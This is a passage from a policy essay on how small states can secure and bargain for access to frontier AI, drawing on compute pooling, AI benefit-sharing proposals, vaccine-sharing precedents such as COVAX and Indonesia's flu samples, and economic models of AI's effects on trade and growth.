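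Access that a supplier can withdraw is still useful to a small state if that supplier would not withdraw at the same time as the others. Time on an Indian or Finnish machine would help if American developers cut the state off, but credits from a second American cloud firm would not help if Washington ordered all American suppliers to stop. China is the most obvious independent source. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion piece. China would be unlikely to join an American embargo, but a small state that accepted Chinese compute could lose its access to American chips.

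### Who is served first in a shortage

It is unclear whether small states buying together could get chips at all during the 2026 shortage. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute shortages of AI processors and the memory chips that go with them to the development of frontier models. The companies behind this demand can sign large contracts years ahead, so chipmakers have good reason to serve them first, while smaller buyers wait or pay more.

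A fund that depends on yearly donations would be one of the smaller buyers and could not promise a manufacturer an order three years ahead. Prices might also rise before the donations arrived. If chips became 20% more expensive between the pledge and the purchase, a fund that expected to buy 10,000 would get about 8,300. An OpenAI representative on the 2025 panel said the problem went beyond unequal access because "everyone needs more". When every supplier has a queue of larger customers, combining orders gets small states a smaller discount than it otherwise would, though it may at least get the supplier's attention.

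The closest precedent is the vaccine alliance Gavi, which several people want to copy for AI. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, from the Brazilian think tank ITS Rio, draws on Gavi's history to propose an alliance that buys compute. Fabro Steibel, who heads ITS Rio, explained at the 2025 panel that one group would raise the money, another would decide what to buy and a third would distribute the compute. Gavi's model works well for routine vaccines because manufacturers can plan production around its large, regular orders.

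Pooled buying was harder for Covid-19 vaccines. Gavi helped run COVAX, a pool that aimed to deliver about two billion doses in 2021. Rich countries had already signed contracts directly with manufacturers, and that spring India, home of the pool's main supplier, held back exports to vaccinate its own people. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022. A pool that rents its chips would be more exposed than COVAX was, because a supplier can withdraw access to compute but cannot take back a delivered dose.

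Israel, with about nine million people, got COVID-19 vaccines early by paying a high price and agreeing to give Pfizer data on how the vaccine performed across the whole population. Its small size and good health records made it useful to Pfizer because it could vaccinate most adults within months and track the results. An AI developer might similarly value results from a whole country's schools or clinics, and might reserve capacity in return. But the same evidence from a second country would be worth less to the developer, and the first country would have to negotiate again for the next model.

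Small states that want a fallback in a shortage could also buy used AI chips that the leading developers no longer want. A ministry can run an open-weight model on older chips, so it doesn't have to compete with those developers for the newest ones. The large companies will have hundreds of thousands of used chips to sell as they replace their equipment. A fund with a few hundred million dollars could buy some of them and pay a shared team to keep them running. It would not have to outbid anyone for new memory, because used AI chips already include it.

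## Would promises to share AI's benefits be kept?

A fund that buys used chips needs donors who pay every year, and a guarantee of access needs a government that keeps its word years later. Both are forms of benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides benefit sharing into sharing resources (such as chips, data and skilled people), sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money that AI earns.

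Supporters of benefit sharing have different goals. Some want poor countries to grow faster, which cheap access to AI or cash would help with. Others want countries to rely less on foreign technology, so they prefer sharing resources that countries can use to build their own. The governments of leading AI states may share to win markets, allies or support for their safety rules, and they may prefer recipients that depend on them.

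Companies already sell access to AI in most countries, and Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing could be unnecessary. But price is still a barrier in the poorest countries. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which is at least a fifth of average income in a low-income country. Governments have given little help with such costs. From January 2020 to September 2023, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorized nearly $8 million to finance foreign purchases of American AI.

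Money gives a small state the most freedom, because the state can spend it on chips, AI access or things unrelated to AI.

### A pledge made before the profits exist

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit to giving away part of any extremely large profits, and that they make this commitment before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The rate rises in steps, like an income tax, based on the company's profits as a share of world output, so inflation and ordinary growth do not trigger a payment.

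The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Band, as a share of world output | Profit in the band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
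| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. The paper leaves open who would receive the money, which could matter more to a small state than the rates. An equal split among about 10 billion people would give each person $49 a year, or $146 million for a country of three million. If the money were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, the same country would get $2.5 billion.

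The clause would bring in little at today's profits. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. A company earning $200 billion would owe 1% of the remaining $80 billion, or $800 million.

A company that promises early to share its AI profits takes on a small expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060, and put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, one to two times what the most generous American company gave away in 2015. (At a discount rate of exactly 10%, the expected cost is nearly $1 billion.) The low expected cost also supports the paper's argument that signing would be legal, because American courts judge a corporate gift by what it was likely to cost when managers promised it. If a developer today saw a 10% chance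 of owing the same sum from 2036, the expected cost would be about $190 billion, and shareholders would have a much better case against signing.

The paper concedes that taxing windfall profits might be better, but notes that the clause can send money abroad, which most taxes do not. It also suggests that the clause could excuse a company whose combined tax and clause payments became too heavy. This exemption is dangerous for a small state, because a new American tax could then reduce what foreigners receive.

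### What the developers have promised

No leading developer has adopted the Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest, with an early structure that capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to its nonprofit. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead. Dennis and colleagues surveyed the AI supply chain and found no other company whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold.

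In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier that year, so 5% would be worth about $50 billion. If the baseline were $1 trillion and the value rose to $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the fund's stake to 7%, worth $105 billion.

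Unlike the Windfall Clause, this fund would have something to give even at today's profits. But Anthropic would own the fund outright, and has said only that it might explore large donations to charities or payments to "specific populations". Pollard and Grantham-Philips report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose the beneficiaries. Other offers are limited to the United States. Elon Musk has promised a share of SpaceX "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

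Even a generous version of the Anthropic fund would bring a small state little money. If it paid out 4% of $50 billion a year and divided that equally among everyone in the world, each person would get 24 cents, and a country of three million would get about $730,000. The domestic fallback described earlier might cost that country $30 million a year.

### Access in return for restraint

Governments could also offer benefits in exchange for cooperation on safety. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament.

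*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) adapts this bargain to AI. Members would regulate frontier AI on their own territory to prevent catastrophes. The members that gain most from AI would share its benefits with the rest, who could choose among subsidized access, reserved computing capacity, help with adapting models, and cash. Members would also prevent outsiders from getting the most dangerous systems and the chips needed to build them. A member that broke the rules could lose its supply of advanced chips and models.

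Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rewarding states with access to the most advanced chips. A state could import them only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Under one plan reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), certified states would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

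Few small states will ever train a dangerous model, so they would lose almost nothing by promising not to. Inspecting data centers and tracking chips would take up officials' time, which is scarcer in a small country. The ban on dealing with outsiders could be a much greater burden. If China stayed out, a member might have to give up Chinese chips, and also Chinese open-weight models if the group judged them dangerous enough. These models are now a small state's best fallback, so giving them up would mean exchanging protection against a cutoff for a promise that there will not be one.

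Other members would want a small state to sign because one gap can undermine the rules for everyone. Even if all the large countries regulated, a careless developer could rent a data center in a small country that did not, and a country of three million can easily host one. Smugglers can also use a small port as easily as a large one. A country's bargaining power would therefore depend more on its data centers, electricity and shipping routes than on its population. Singapore would have a lot, and a landlocked country with no big data centers would have little.

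But the United States often doesn't need to offer benefits in exchange for cooperation. The November 2026 rule required exporters to get licenses to send advanced chips to Singapore and offered Singapore nothing in return. The United States has reason to offer benefits for an agreement only if it provides something that export licensing does not, such as inspectors inside data centers or a customs service that looks for diverted chips.

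Small states that promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got modest help in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, has a technical assistance fund with a target of a little over €90 million a year, or roughly €600,000 for each of about 150 countries. Sweden and Switzerland had looked into building a bomb and gave up a real option when they joined the treaty, but most small states had no such option. India never signed, tested weapons, and in 2008 still won an exemption that let it buy civilian nuclear technology, because the United States wanted a partnership with it. A small state that stayed out could not count on the same treatment.

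### A promise that falls due too late

Suppose a small state's cooperation is worth 5 a year to a leading AI state, which gives up 3 a year by sharing AI in return. The small state agrees to drop a fallback worth 2 a year to it. The leading state gains by keeping its promise as long as the cooperation is worth more than 3. If better monitoring or a longer lead reduces that value to 1, the leading state does better to stop sharing, and the small state has neither the shared benefits nor the fallback. Dennis and colleagues warn of this outcome, in which a country that planned around promised benefits ends up more vulnerable than before.

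*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the similar problem of how the United States could convince hostile states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One difficulty is that a penalty large enough to deter a government today might be trivial to one that AI has made much richer or stronger. Another is that governments change their minds or lose elections. Norway was on the list of trusted countries in January 2025, and by November 2026 the list no longer existed.

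A government can make a promise more credible by announcing it publicly, so that breaking it would be embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough, since American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreigners when the United States gains from it. The record on foreign aid is also discouraging. Rich countries have had a UN target of 0.7% of national income since 1970, but in 2023 only five of 31 met it, and the United States gave 0.24%.

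Strong states sometimes gain by limiting themselves. In the model of economic coercion described at the start, a dominant state does better if it commits to modest demands, because customers who fear exploitation build alternatives. Patell and Guest argue that restraint makes a preventive attack on the United States less likely. A small state cannot threaten such an attack, and losing its business would matter little to the United States. It benefits from American restraint mainly when Washington worries about losing larger customers and offers everyone the same terms.

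Patell and Guest's other remedy is to act in advance to make the promise difficult or impossible to break. For benefit sharing, that would mean giving the small state something of lasting value when it signs, while the other side still wants its cooperation.

### Vaccine doses promised and delivered in 2021

COVAX, the vaccine pool that India's export ban held up in 2021, shows what can happen to a promise to share a scarce product that everyone wants. It planned to deliver two billion doses that year, up to 1.1 billion of them under contracts with one company, the Serum Institute of India. By mid-May it had delivered about 65 million doses instead of the 170 million due by then. In September it cut its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion, and it ended the year below one billion. By then people worldwide had received about nine billion doses.

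India resumed exports to COVAX in November 2021, and deliveries rose quickly once rich countries had more doses than they needed. COVAX had supplied nearly two billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, two years after its original target date. A delay that long leads to many deaths in a pandemic, and it would make a promise to share frontier AI nearly worthless, because countries can already download open-weight models that are a few months behind the frontier.

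The Serum Institute broke its contracts because the Indian government stopped its vaccine exports, just as the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners in June 2026. Such orders affect rich countries too. In March 2021, Italy used new European export rules to block 250,000 doses that Australia had bought.

Bhutan, with fewer than 800,000 people, received 550,000 Covid vaccine doses from India early in 2021 and gave most of its adults a first dose within about two weeks. India's export ban then left it without second doses until July, when it got 500,000 from the United States through COVAX and 250,000 from Denmark. A country this small is cheap to help, and several donors could each have covered a large part of its needs. The same would be true of computing capacity for a few essential services, if the donors did not all stop at once.

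### Indonesia's virus samples

Indonesia is the best example of a poorer country turning something others needed into a formal sharing agreement. It had more than 230 million people but little economic weight, and by early 2007 it had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Countries sent flu samples to foreign laboratories through a World Health Organization (WHO) network, and the laboratories passed strains on to vaccine makers. After Indonesia learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking, its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples. She argued that Indonesians would not be able to afford the vaccines that companies made from them.

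Vaccine makers and rich governments needed the samples because the virus was changing and many of its newest versions were in Indonesia. Critics accused Indonesia of endangering everyone, including its own people. The negotiations took four years. The 2009 swine flu pandemic began during them, and rich countries bought most of the vaccine in advance. Governments and companies pledged about 200 million doses to poorer countries, and WHO delivered 78 million.

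In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Companies that use WHO's flu surveillance network now pay half its running costs, $28 million a year. The large vaccine makers sign contracts promising WHO about a tenth of their pandemic flu vaccine as they produce it, some donated and the rest at affordable prices.

The money has arrived every year, but the vaccine promise is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since it was made. When one comes, a government could still ban exports from factories on its territory. Even so, it was sensible to demand doses as they leave the production line, rather than after rich countries have been supplied, because this rules out the excuse that supply is not yet sufficient.

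*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that earlier efforts to share benefits in health and space rarely reduced imbalances of power. It suggests that India, whose market the American AI companies badly want, might demand better terms. Indonesia's refusal partly supports this idea, because the framework covers small countries that had withheld nothing. But a large country bargaining over AI can keep the concessions for itself, whereas Indonesia demanded a change in the rules for everyone.

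### The sharing annex of the pandemic treaty

WHO's members tried to extend the flu arrangement to other diseases in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO and donate at least half of that share. The members left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and the treaty cannot take effect until they agree on the annex.

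WHO member states missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and whether to leave out flu viruses. After two more weeks of talks in November, a Brazilian negotiator described considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

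The United States left WHO in January 2026, so the annex will not bind it. Since late 2025 it has been asking African governments for pathogen samples in separate health aid agreements. A country that accepts gets its aid now, but if enough countries accept, the others have less bargaining power from withholding their samples.

### What could a small state withhold in AI?

Indonesia had samples that others needed quickly and could not get elsewhere, and it lost little money by keeping them. Small states have nothing in AI that clearly matches this. Text in a minor language may be hard to replace, but developers have little commercial reason to want it, and they have already copied much of it from the internet.

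Complete national health records are more valuable. In 1998 the Swiss drug company Roche agreed to pay up to $200 million to deCODE, a company studying the genes of Iceland's 270,000 people, and promised Icelanders free access to any resulting drugs. An AI developer working on medicine might pay for similar records from Estonia or Denmark. The country would do better to take money upfront than a share of future products, and to let the developer work with the records on domestic computers instead of handing over copies. Even then, the records would lose value as other countries offered theirs.

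Evidence about AI failures and attacks is more like virus samples. If an AI system attacked a small country's hospitals in a new way, developers and foreign governments would want the logs immediately. But withholding them would leave the country without expert help, and the same system would probably soon attack somewhere else, giving others their own evidence. Indonesia had a similar weakness when it withheld virus samples, and that weakness has since grown. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine from a published genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus.

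Consent to inspections may be the most useful thing a small state can offer, since nobody else can give it for that state's territory. It would become more valuable if frontier AI grew so dangerous that governments wanted to check large data centers everywhere, and less valuable if those governments could monitor chips remotely or refuse to export them.

### Sharing without spreading danger

Wider access could also do harm. Dennis and colleagues note that it could help more people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and bring more competitors into a race in which developers spend too little effort on safety. Poorer countries might suffer most because they have less money to protect themselves. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. O'Keefe therefore wants shared assets to be useless to a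 country that leaves the agreement.

The ability to make shared chips or models useless protects a leading state if the recipient breaks the rules, but the leading state can also use it to get a concession, which is what a small state fears. The table compares what a small state might receive.

| What the state receives | Can the giver take it back? | Could it spread dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
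| Access to a frontier model online | Yes, within hours | Somewhat, though the developer can watch for misuse |
| Weights of a frontier model | No | Yes, permanently |
| Weights of a model that is already public | No | No more than publication already has |
| A few hundred chips on its territory | Not easily, but it can refuse replacements | Little, as they are too few for frontier training |
| Yearly payments | It can stop paying | Very little |
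| Company shares | Only by freezing or seizing them | Very little |

Security concerns are a strong reason not to give away the weights of the best models, but a weak reason to withhold a modest number of chips and a weaker one to withhold money. A small state can therefore ask for chips and cash at signing without demanding anything a reasonable security official would have to refuse, and treat access to frontier models as an extra that may not last.

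Shares are safer than yearly payments, but the country where they are held can still freeze them. In August 2021, after the Taliban took Kabul, the US government froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in the United States. A state that received shares in an American AI company could reduce this risk by selling some each year and spending the money on equipment and engineers at home.

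## What happens to small states' leverage if the AI lead widens?

How much a few hundred chips or a block of company shares will be worth to a small state in ten years depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four possible worlds that differ in how fast the best systems improve and in the size of the frontier premium, the gap between those systems and cheap alternatives.

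Faster progress raises the premium even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind. In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long as open ones can.

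### What a small state could trade in four scenarios

In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progress is fast and the premium is large. American developers learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that control of a supply-chain chokepoint is useful in almost every future and most useful in this one. But few small states control a chokepoint alone, and fast AI research might help buyers design substitutes sooner.

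Most small states would have only their territory left to bargain with, such as a site for a military base, a port on a shipping route, or data centers that foreign inspectors want to enter. Relying on territory is risky. In the interview summary *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht warns that a dominant power may want a country's land or resources, and that a country without economic leverage could do little about it.

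The Tiered Access scenario combines slower progress with a large premium. Leading governments would sort customers by how much they trust them, as the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule did. A small state could offer strict customs checks on chips, secure data centers and networks without Chinese equipment, all of which cost it little. A promise of access would be worth more than in Chokepoint World because each model stays useful for longer.

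In Transform or Die, progress is fast but cheap models are close behind, so firms and countries that reorganize slowly lose business. A small state could credibly threaten to change suppliers. According to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), African developers already choose models for affordability and access. *Everyone is hedging* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) reports that rivalry between Washington and Beijing gives some power to countries in between, but it also quotes a description of Kazakhstan, which takes investment from both, as being in a "very precarious spot". A small state could also offer a developer quick decisions and a nationwide trial. Leicht and Ball note that this kind of transformation needs a functioning economy and bureaucracy, which the least developed countries often lack.

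Adopt for Advantage is the easiest world for a small state. Progress is slow, alternatives are good, and the state can buy AI much as it buys other software. It needs money and competent officials more than political favors.

Experts disagree sharply about whether the ability to build frontier models will concentrate or spread. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of more than 350 people, published in July 2026. Of those surveyed, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens would. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle of the scale, so a government that planned for the average forecast would be preparing for an outcome few respondents expected. More than 60% thought that a serious accident, or a government takeover of a leading developer,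 would concentrate this ability, and more than 65% thought that a major open release would spread it.

### Is access enough?

A small state could keep its access to the best models in all four worlds and still do badly if most of the money from AI goes to someone else.

The history of innovation is somewhat reassuring for small states. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Competitors copied the innovations, prices fell, and customers got the rest. AI companies might also earn little compared with the factories, farms and brands that use their models.

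Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that AI would supply the thinking but would still need machines, materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. For example, an American system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots. If several AI companies competed for the job, the factory could keep most of the gain, but a company with no competitors could charge enough to take most of it.

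Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, also expects the outcome to depend on the market, and sorts possible markets by how interchangeable models become and how much they cost to build. The leading developers earn the large profits investors expect only if models stay different from one another and very expensive to build. The companies that supply chips and computing do well in every case, so some of the gains would flow out of a small state even if models became almost free.

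Germany has a lot of factories, while a country of three million may have farmland, hydroelectric dams, a port or a few well-known brands, which could become more valuable as AI gets cheaper. A call center has little to sell except its workers' time. When a foreign company owns the factory, as in most of Singapore's chip industry, much of the gain goes to its shareholders abroad.

Using foreign AI can save a firm money but leave its country worse off. Suppose an accounting firm with only local clients replaces $100 of a local accountant's work with a foreign AI agent that costs $60. The firm or its clients save $40, but $60 leaves the country. The country ends up $20 better off if the accountant finds another job that pays $80, but $60 worse off if the accountant stays unemployed.

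*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a small open economy in which wages cannot fall below a certain floor, so displaced workers may not find other jobs. With Brazilian figures, if the AI supplier takes more than about 15% of the saving from using agents, further use of them in local services lowers the country's value added (its output minus what it pays for the agents), however little the agents cost to run. For exporters the threshold is about 66%, because lower costs let them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents. The same formulas with the paper's Mexican figures give about 17% for local services and 45% for exporters.

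These thresholds apply once wages have reached the floor. With full employment, using agents that save money raises output. Consumers can also gain when agents get cheaper, even if national income falls. But the thresholds show why access alone may not be enough. A small state also needs competing AI suppliers and other work for the people agents displace.

### When the price of exports falls

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) shows how a country could become poorer without importing any AI. The example is a country that exports only the products of cheap labor and imports its consumption goods. That country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, equal the world wage for that labor.

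In their model, world output is *K*^*α* *L*^(1−*α*), where *K* is capital, including skills, and *L* is basic labor. Labor's share of income is 1 − *α*. New technology raises *α* by letting capital take over some of workers' tasks.

If this cuts labor's share from 70% to 60%, wages fall unless output rises by at least a sixth. With two units of capital per worker, output rises by 7% and wages fall by 8%. With ten units, output rises by 26% and wages rise by 8%. For a small change starting from a 70% share, wages fall if there are fewer than about 4.2 units of capital per worker. Firms find the technology profitable above one unit, so between 1 and 4.2 units of capital per worker they adopt it, and the world gets richer while the labor-exporting country gets poorer.

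The loss may not last. Higher returns encourage people to invest in more capital, which raises wages, and in the simplest version of the model workers end up better off. Workers can lose permanently if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If machines can fully replace workers, the owners of that resource get all the long-run gains. A mineral exporter could then prosper while a service exporter declined, though Korinek and Stiglitz also show that resource-saving technology could impoverish countries that export natural resources. A national government can tax the winners to compensate the losers, but there is no world government to do this between countries.

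Today's AI is better at office work than at low-skilled manufacturing. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) estimates how much of the work in 141 countries frontier AI could affect, and finds rich countries substantially more exposed than poor ones. A poor country can still be exposed through its customers or its migrants. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but remittances from Russia, which is very exposed, are worth 37% of its output. Counting them raises Tajikistan's exposure above average.

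Uruguay, Costa Rica and Mauritius all sell software or business services abroad. Suppose a country of three million depends on such exports and has 200,000 people doing this work, each completing 1,000 jobs a year at $50 a job.

| Case | Jobs sold | Price | Export income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200 million | $50 | $10 billion |
| Price falls by half | 200 million | $25 | $5 billion |
| Output per worker doubles, same price | 400 million | $50 | $20 billion |
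| Both | 400 million | $25 | $10 billion |
| Both, and AI costs $5 a job | 400 million | $25 | $8 billion after paying for AI |

If the country's national income is $60 billion, a $5 billion loss is about 8% of it before any knock-on effects, and a $10 billion gain is about 17%. The knock-on effects could be large. In Levy Yeyati's model with Brazilian figures, a 1% fall in export prices lowers national income by about 2.4% once wages have reached the floor, because exporters cut production and the workers they lay off find no other work.

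The productivity gain in the table may be less ambitious than it looks, because agents can now complete whole jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites evidence that an AI assistant raised workers' productivity by 15% on average, but that assistant was a chatbot that only helped workers do their jobs.

Access to frontier AI does not determine which case the country ends up in. If only this country had the AI, it could double its output without affecting the world price, because its exports are a tiny part of the market. But its competitors would have the same models, and competition would lower the price as costs fell. The country's income would then depend on how much sales volume rose. If the price halved and the country kept its share of the market, it would still earn $10 billion if sales volume doubled. If sales volume rose by only 41%, it would earn $7.1 billion and need 141,000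 workers instead of 200,000.

All this assumes that customers still need a person to do part of the job. If they don't, they can buy directly from the AI developer, and the country sells nothing, however good its own access. The optimists and the pessimists therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will complement or replace the labor a country sells. Having many good AI suppliers to choose from can give a small state strong bargaining power over them, but the same AI can ruin its main export.

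### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn its output into more labor, which would produce still more output, and its growth would speed up. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so larger economies would grow faster and pull further ahead. If countries instead grew at the same steady rate, their relative sizes would stay the same.

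Suppose the leader starts with 70% of world output and does not trade with other countries. When its economy has doubled, the others have grown by 27%, and the leader's share is 79%. When its economy has grown tenfold, the others have grown by 63% in total, and the leader's share is 93%.

Whether a leader can outgrow the rest of the world depends on its starting share of output. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and everyone else would outgrow it if they traded together. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, or a trading bloc that has more than half. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might also pass half alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

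Forethought's most convincing objection to this argument is that other countries can copy technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. To prevent copying, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, which would reduce American income. Forethought tentatively concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only with a determined, well-coordinated effort. It thinks the most likely version is a US-led group trying to outgrow authoritarian states. It also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

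A country with $60 billion of income has about 0.05% of world output, so it would not affect which bloc grew fastest, but its ability to trade with the winning bloc would matter. It would lose more by leaving that bloc than it does by leaving a supplier today, so the bloc could demand more in return for membership.

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects countries without frontier AI to fall behind and lose influence, even if their economies grow at rates that look good by today's standards. Their exports would buy a shrinking share of a fast-growing world economy, and delays of a few months in getting each new model could add up.

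A small state has much less of this influence to lose than a middle power such as Japan. Suppose a small state spends $100 million a year on AI from a supplier with $100 billion in sales, or 0.1% of the supplier's business. If the supplier grows tenfold while the state's spending doubles, that share falls to 0.02%, but the supplier would hardly notice losing the state's business in either case. Some small states could even gain, because Leicht expects tourism and some handmade goods to stay scarce and valuable, and people in a richer world would probably pay more to visit Iceland.

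### How fast the effects arrive

According to METR, the best models in March 2025 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By November 2026, public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set with easily checked answers. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many AI company leaders expect further scaling to bring superintelligence within three to five years, though other researchers are more skeptical. If AI takes over most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, according to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*.

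Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds a similar disagreement about pace in the wider debate about jobs, where people who are alarmed expect companies to adopt AI almost seamlessly, while more patient observers expect unreliable systems and the work of reorganizing to slow adoption.

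METR's results are compatible with this view because they measure what models can do, not what organizations do with them. A ministry that takes five years to change its procedures will take that long however quickly models improve.

The slow pace of adoption protects small states unevenly, however. Customers can check the results of much exported software and back-office work, and they are often large foreign companies with the money and staff to adopt AI early. The price of a country's exports could therefore fall within a couple of years, while its own offices and schools take much longer to become more productive. For a service exporter, this is worse than fast change everywhere. A small country may be able to shorten the delay at home, since it has fewer ministries and companies to persuade.

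### Does leverage have to be used early?

Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window for shaping how AI spreads. Washington therefore has a reason to win partners now. If the lead widened instead, Washington would need them less. Either way, a small state whose main asset is its alignment with the United States may get better terms today than in five years.

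The case for waiting is strongest if cheap models keep up with the frontier, because the state's fallback then improves without effort. India got what it wanted from IBM only after other suppliers had appeared. An early deal can also be a bad one. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks proposals for Europe to offer cloud companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks in return for access to frontier models, and expects such deals to deepen Europe's dependence.

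A buyer that stops doing the work itself also loses bargaining power over time. In Levy Yeyati's model, the price of an AI agent depends partly on what it would cost to do the job locally. Suppose that cost is $10, the supplier's cost is $2, and the two sides split the saving equally. The price is then $6. If, several years later, few local people remember how to do the job and doing it locally would cost $14, the supplier can charge $8 at renewal. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because its choices hardly affect the country's pool of skills. A government could prevent it by paying some people to keep doing the work.

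Competition would solve the problem more cheaply. If another supplier offered the same job for $5, including the cost of switching, the price would be $5 at both dates. Gahntz likewise recommends measures that make systems work together and reduce the cost of changing cloud providers, because they help in almost every future. A state therefore doesn't have to guess which of the four worlds it will live in, and it can put many of these measures into its own contracts now.

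For the rest, a sensible rule is to sell early what is likely to lose value and, as with benefit sharing, to take payment at signing. Political alignment, early adoption and evidence from a national trial are worth most while few other states offer them. A state should be slower to sell land, power plants and established brands, which may become more valuable if AI gets cheap.

A state can also buy shares in the companies that gain from AI. Norway, with fewer than six million people, has a national fund that owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including the big chip and cloud firms. If AI lowered the value of Norway's exports, it would probably also raise the value of some of these shares.

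The service exporter in the table could do this on a smaller scale. Suppose it invested $3 billion, or 5% of a year's national income, in a broad range of AI and chip companies. If the lead widened and the shares tripled, it would gain $6 billion, a little more than one year's loss from halved export prices. If the shares lost half their value, it would lose $1.5 billion, but its workers could probably still sell their services. It should include chip companies because they profit in all of Gahntz's markets. It would have to invest before the lead widened, while the shares were still cheap, and few countries that depend on low-wage exports have $3 billion to spare.
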